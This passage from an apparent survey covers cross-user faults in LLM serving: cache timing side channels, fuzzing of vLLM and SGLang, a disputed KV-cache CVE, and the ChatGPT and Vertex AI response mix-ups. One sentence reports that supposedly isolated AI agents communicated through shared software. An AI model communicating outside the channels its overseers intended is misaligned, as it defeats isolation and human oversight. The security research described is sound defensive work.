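If the provider doesn't cache, both sets of timings come from the same distribution and D is usually small. With 250 timings in each set, the probability that D is at least d by chance is about exp(−250 d²). Gu and colleagues required this probability to be below one in 100 million, which corresponds to a D of about 0.27. They required an even lower probability when they ran several tests on the same service.

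They detected caching at eight providers, and seven of these shared a cache between unrelated customers.

| Who shared a cache | Services |
|---|---|
| All customers | Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate (Llama models); OpenAI and Microsoft Azure (an embedding model) |
| Members of one organisation | Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku), OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) |

A service may be caching even if a test finds no significant difference in its response times. Gu and colleagues found none for DeepSeek, although the service reported how many tokens came from its cache.

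Gu and colleagues could often tell a cache hit from a miss when the shared text was long, but their accuracy fell to chance as the text got shorter. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, so they couldn't recover an unknown prompt one token at a time.

The auditors also found that when they sent OpenAI's embedding model the same text repeatedly, the fast responses differed from most of the normal ones by about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ in each coordinate. They suspect that the cache stored its keys and values at lower precision. OpenAI was sharing this cache between customers at the time, so one customer's request could probably change the last digits of another's result.

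Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service. In late 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic documented cache sharing within an organisation, and DeepSeek said that it kept each user's cache separate. Providers can change these policies at any time, so the audit is weak evidence about how they isolate caches in 2026.

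### Searching the engines for faults

Developers often look for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on many automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. Ordinary fuzzing tools vary one input at a time. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind CORUN) describes GRIEF, a tool that varies whole schedules of requests. GRIEF changes when requests arrive, how long they are, which ones begin with the same text and which ones the client cancels. It keeps the schedules that strain the server and varies them further.

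To exclude changes caused by rounding, GRIEF repeats any suspicious schedule under controlled conditions and finds the first token that differs. It discards the case as a near-tie if the original token is still almost as likely as the top one, and keeps the case if the original token has become clearly less likely.

In eight-hour runs on vLLM and SGLang with a very small model, Zhao and colleagues found 15 possible vulnerabilities. They say developers confirmed 10 of them. Their breakdown by type covers only 13 of the 15.

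| Kind of fault | Found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation between requests | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown of other requests | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or halt | 2 | 1 |

In one vLLM case, a single client nearly halted service for eight others. The eight were sending ordinary requests and waiting a median of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. Another client then began sending valid but unusual requests, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the ordinary requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no error, and the delays disappeared when the unusual requests stopped.

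This differs from the queueing and memory delays that other studies measured, because the GPU was partly idle. The unusual request gave the host's processor more work at every decode step. The operating system then repeatedly paused the one process that drives the engine for all requests. No scheduling rule inside the engine can help while that process is paused. Zhao and colleagues withhold the exact settings to avoid publishing instructions for reproducing the problem.

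They also crashed SGLang with a mixture of valid requests for a base model and for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model. The server accepted each kind of request by itself, but one combination caused a mismatch between its list of active adapters and the adapters it had loaded. A safety check then ended the program about ten seconds after the replay began. Such a crash stops every user's request on that server.

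### A disputed case of corruption

The fuzzing study's most serious claim is that one request can corrupt another's answer through the KV cache. Zhao and colleagues tested this on vLLM with Qwen3-8B and school-level mathematics problems. They ran each problem alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered the suspected bug. One problem required adding 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model answered 87 in all ten trials when the problem ran alone, but 63 in all ten trials alongside the triggering request, because it left out the 24.

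Zhao and colleagues replaced the trigger's text with two other texts, one a long string of digits, and the victim's wrong answers stayed bit-for-bit identical. That makes it unlikely that the victim's answers drew on the trigger's text, although the paper describes one symptom of the bug as a wrong value copied from another request.

The bug is CVE-2026-7141 in the public catalogue of security flaws. In spring 2026 the entry recommended a patch, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), a copy kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, still shows that recommendation. By 25 August the entry was marked "disputed", according to GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database. The entry now says that the proposed patch didn't fix the problem and quotes an outside explanation that ordinary rounding under different batch shapes could account for the changed answers.

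Much of the evidence fits that explanation. Rounding that depends on the shape of the batch would also give the same wrong answer in every trial, whatever the trigger's wording. The ordinary neighbouring request in the control runs may simply have produced a different shape. In the outfits example, the two answers first differ where one has "24 times 2" and the other "24 multiplied by 2", which looks like a near-tie between synonyms. However, GRIEF is supposed to filter out near-ties before it reports a case. Repeating the test with vLLM's batch-invariant mode would help distinguish the two explanations, since an answer that still changed in that mode would need another cause.

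The dispute concerns one bug and doesn't settle the other six cases of corruption. It does show that a catalogue number is weak evidence of a fault, because a vulnerability database issued this number after one of its own users reported the problem.

### Answers delivered to the wrong person

The clearest cases of one user receiving another's data come from the software around the model. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to redis-py, an open-source library the company's servers used to fetch stored user information.

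The library kept a pool of connections and used each one for many requests in turn. Suppose the server asks for Anna's chat titles and cancels the request before the reply arrives. The reply stays in the connection. When the server next uses that connection to ask for Ben's titles, it takes the first reply waiting there, which is Anna's. Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and caused an error, but the server accepted it if the type was right.

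A change to OpenAI's server that morning had caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made the bug much more likely to appear. The first message of a new conversation may also have been visible to someone else. Other users could have seen the name, email address, payment address and partial card details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI believes that other users saw very few people's data. It worked with the library's maintainers to fix the bug and added checks that the data belongs to the user who requested it.

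A similar fault sent complete model responses to the wrong customers of Google's Vertex AI, a service that also hosts other companies' models. Google discovered the fault on 23 September 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025). Some of its proxies, which pass messages between customers and models, mishandled requests with the header "Expect: 100-continue", which a client uses to ask whether it may send the rest of its request. This put responses out of step with requests on the connection, so a response meant for one request was sent as the answer to a later one.

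The fault affected streamed responses from Claude, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and several other models, but not Google's own Gemini. Google had fixed it for Claude by 26 September and for the other affected models by 28 September. It published the bulletin on 21 October and described the number of misdirected responses only as limited.

In both incidents, the mix-up happened outside the forward pass, so it could have occurred even if the model's arithmetic was perfect. Batch-invariant kernels and proofs that rows stay separate would not have prevented either one. Model instances can also exchange information without any fault in the engine. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through shared software.

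### Reports from users and contributors

Public forums and issue trackers contain many more claims of mixed-up requests, some much better supported than others. In the thread *Qwen3-32B starts hallucinating when CCU increases*, a customer of the provider Groq described a test at temperature 0 with prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 tokens. The answers were normal with up to four simultaneous users, but strange tokens appeared with more. Someone who appeared to work for Groq replied that the cause was a problem with prefix caching, which the company had fixed. The reply partly confirms the customer's report, but it doesn't establish whether anyone received text from another customer's cache.

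vLLM's developers fixed one weakness before it was known to have caused any harm. The engine used Python's built-in hash function to compute the codes of its cached blocks. In a change accepted in early 2025, russellb (2025), in *[Core] Improve hash collision avoidance in prefix caching*, explained that a newer version of Python had made part of the calculation predictable. An attacker might then construct a text with the same code as another user's, and the engine would reuse keys and values from the wrong text. A participant in the forum thread *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache* proposed a stronger function, SHA-256, and timed it on a laptop chip. Computing the codes for a 50,000-token prompt took 3.64 milliseconds instead of 0.83.

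Other proposed fixes for vLLM describe actual mixing, but they were still awaiting acceptance, so the faults remain claims by the people who wrote them:

- AbhiOnGithub, in *[Bugfix] Fix TOCTOU race in KV block allocator causing prefix-cache block theft*, describes a race in which the engine gives one request a cached block that another still needs, so that the second reads the wrong keys and values.
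- factnn (2026), in *[Bugfix] Fix prompt_logprobs non-determinism with prefix caching (issue #42019)*, reports that vLLM can return leftover numbers from an earlier request when a user asks for the log-probabilities of a partly cached prompt.
- parasol-aser blames old entries in the block table for a case with up to seven different outputs in 20 runs at temperature 0.

The last report is the hardest to explain by rounding, because the person who found the problem still saw it with batch-invariant mode on. But that mode doesn't cover every combination of model and kernel, as Qin and colleagues' tests on Gemma showed, so the report doesn't prove that old entries are the cause.

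Operators can add safeguards before anyone settles such claims. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes a check that compares records of which part of the cache belongs to which request, and stops a request if they don't match. With one to eight requests running at once, the check reduced throughput by 0.38% to 0.79%. Cloudflare can turn it on for each deployment separately.

### What the public record leaves out

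Published accounts probably underrepresent subtle faults, because such faults are harder to notice. Someone who sees a stranger's chat titles knows that something is wrong, but someone who gets 63 instead of 87 probably blames the model. Anthropic could not at first distinguish complaints about its three bugs from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

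Anyone can read the issue trackers of vLLM and SGLang, but a company with a private engine can fix a fault without telling anyone. The longer list of known faults in open-source engines therefore doesn't mean that those engines are less safe.

The few published percentages are not rates of cross-user errors. OpenAI's 1.2% is the share of subscribers whose details someone else might have seen, and Anthropic's 16% comes from one hour of a routing error. The fuzzing study can't give a rate either, because GRIEF searches for the schedules most likely to cause problems, and these might be common or very rare in ordinary traffic.

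An operator could estimate the rate of mix-ups by checking a random sample of answers, but rare faults require very large samples. If the operator checks n independent answers and finds no mix-up, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 answers, that limit is 3 in 10,000. A service with 10 million requests a day could stay below that limit and still mix up almost 3,000 of them.
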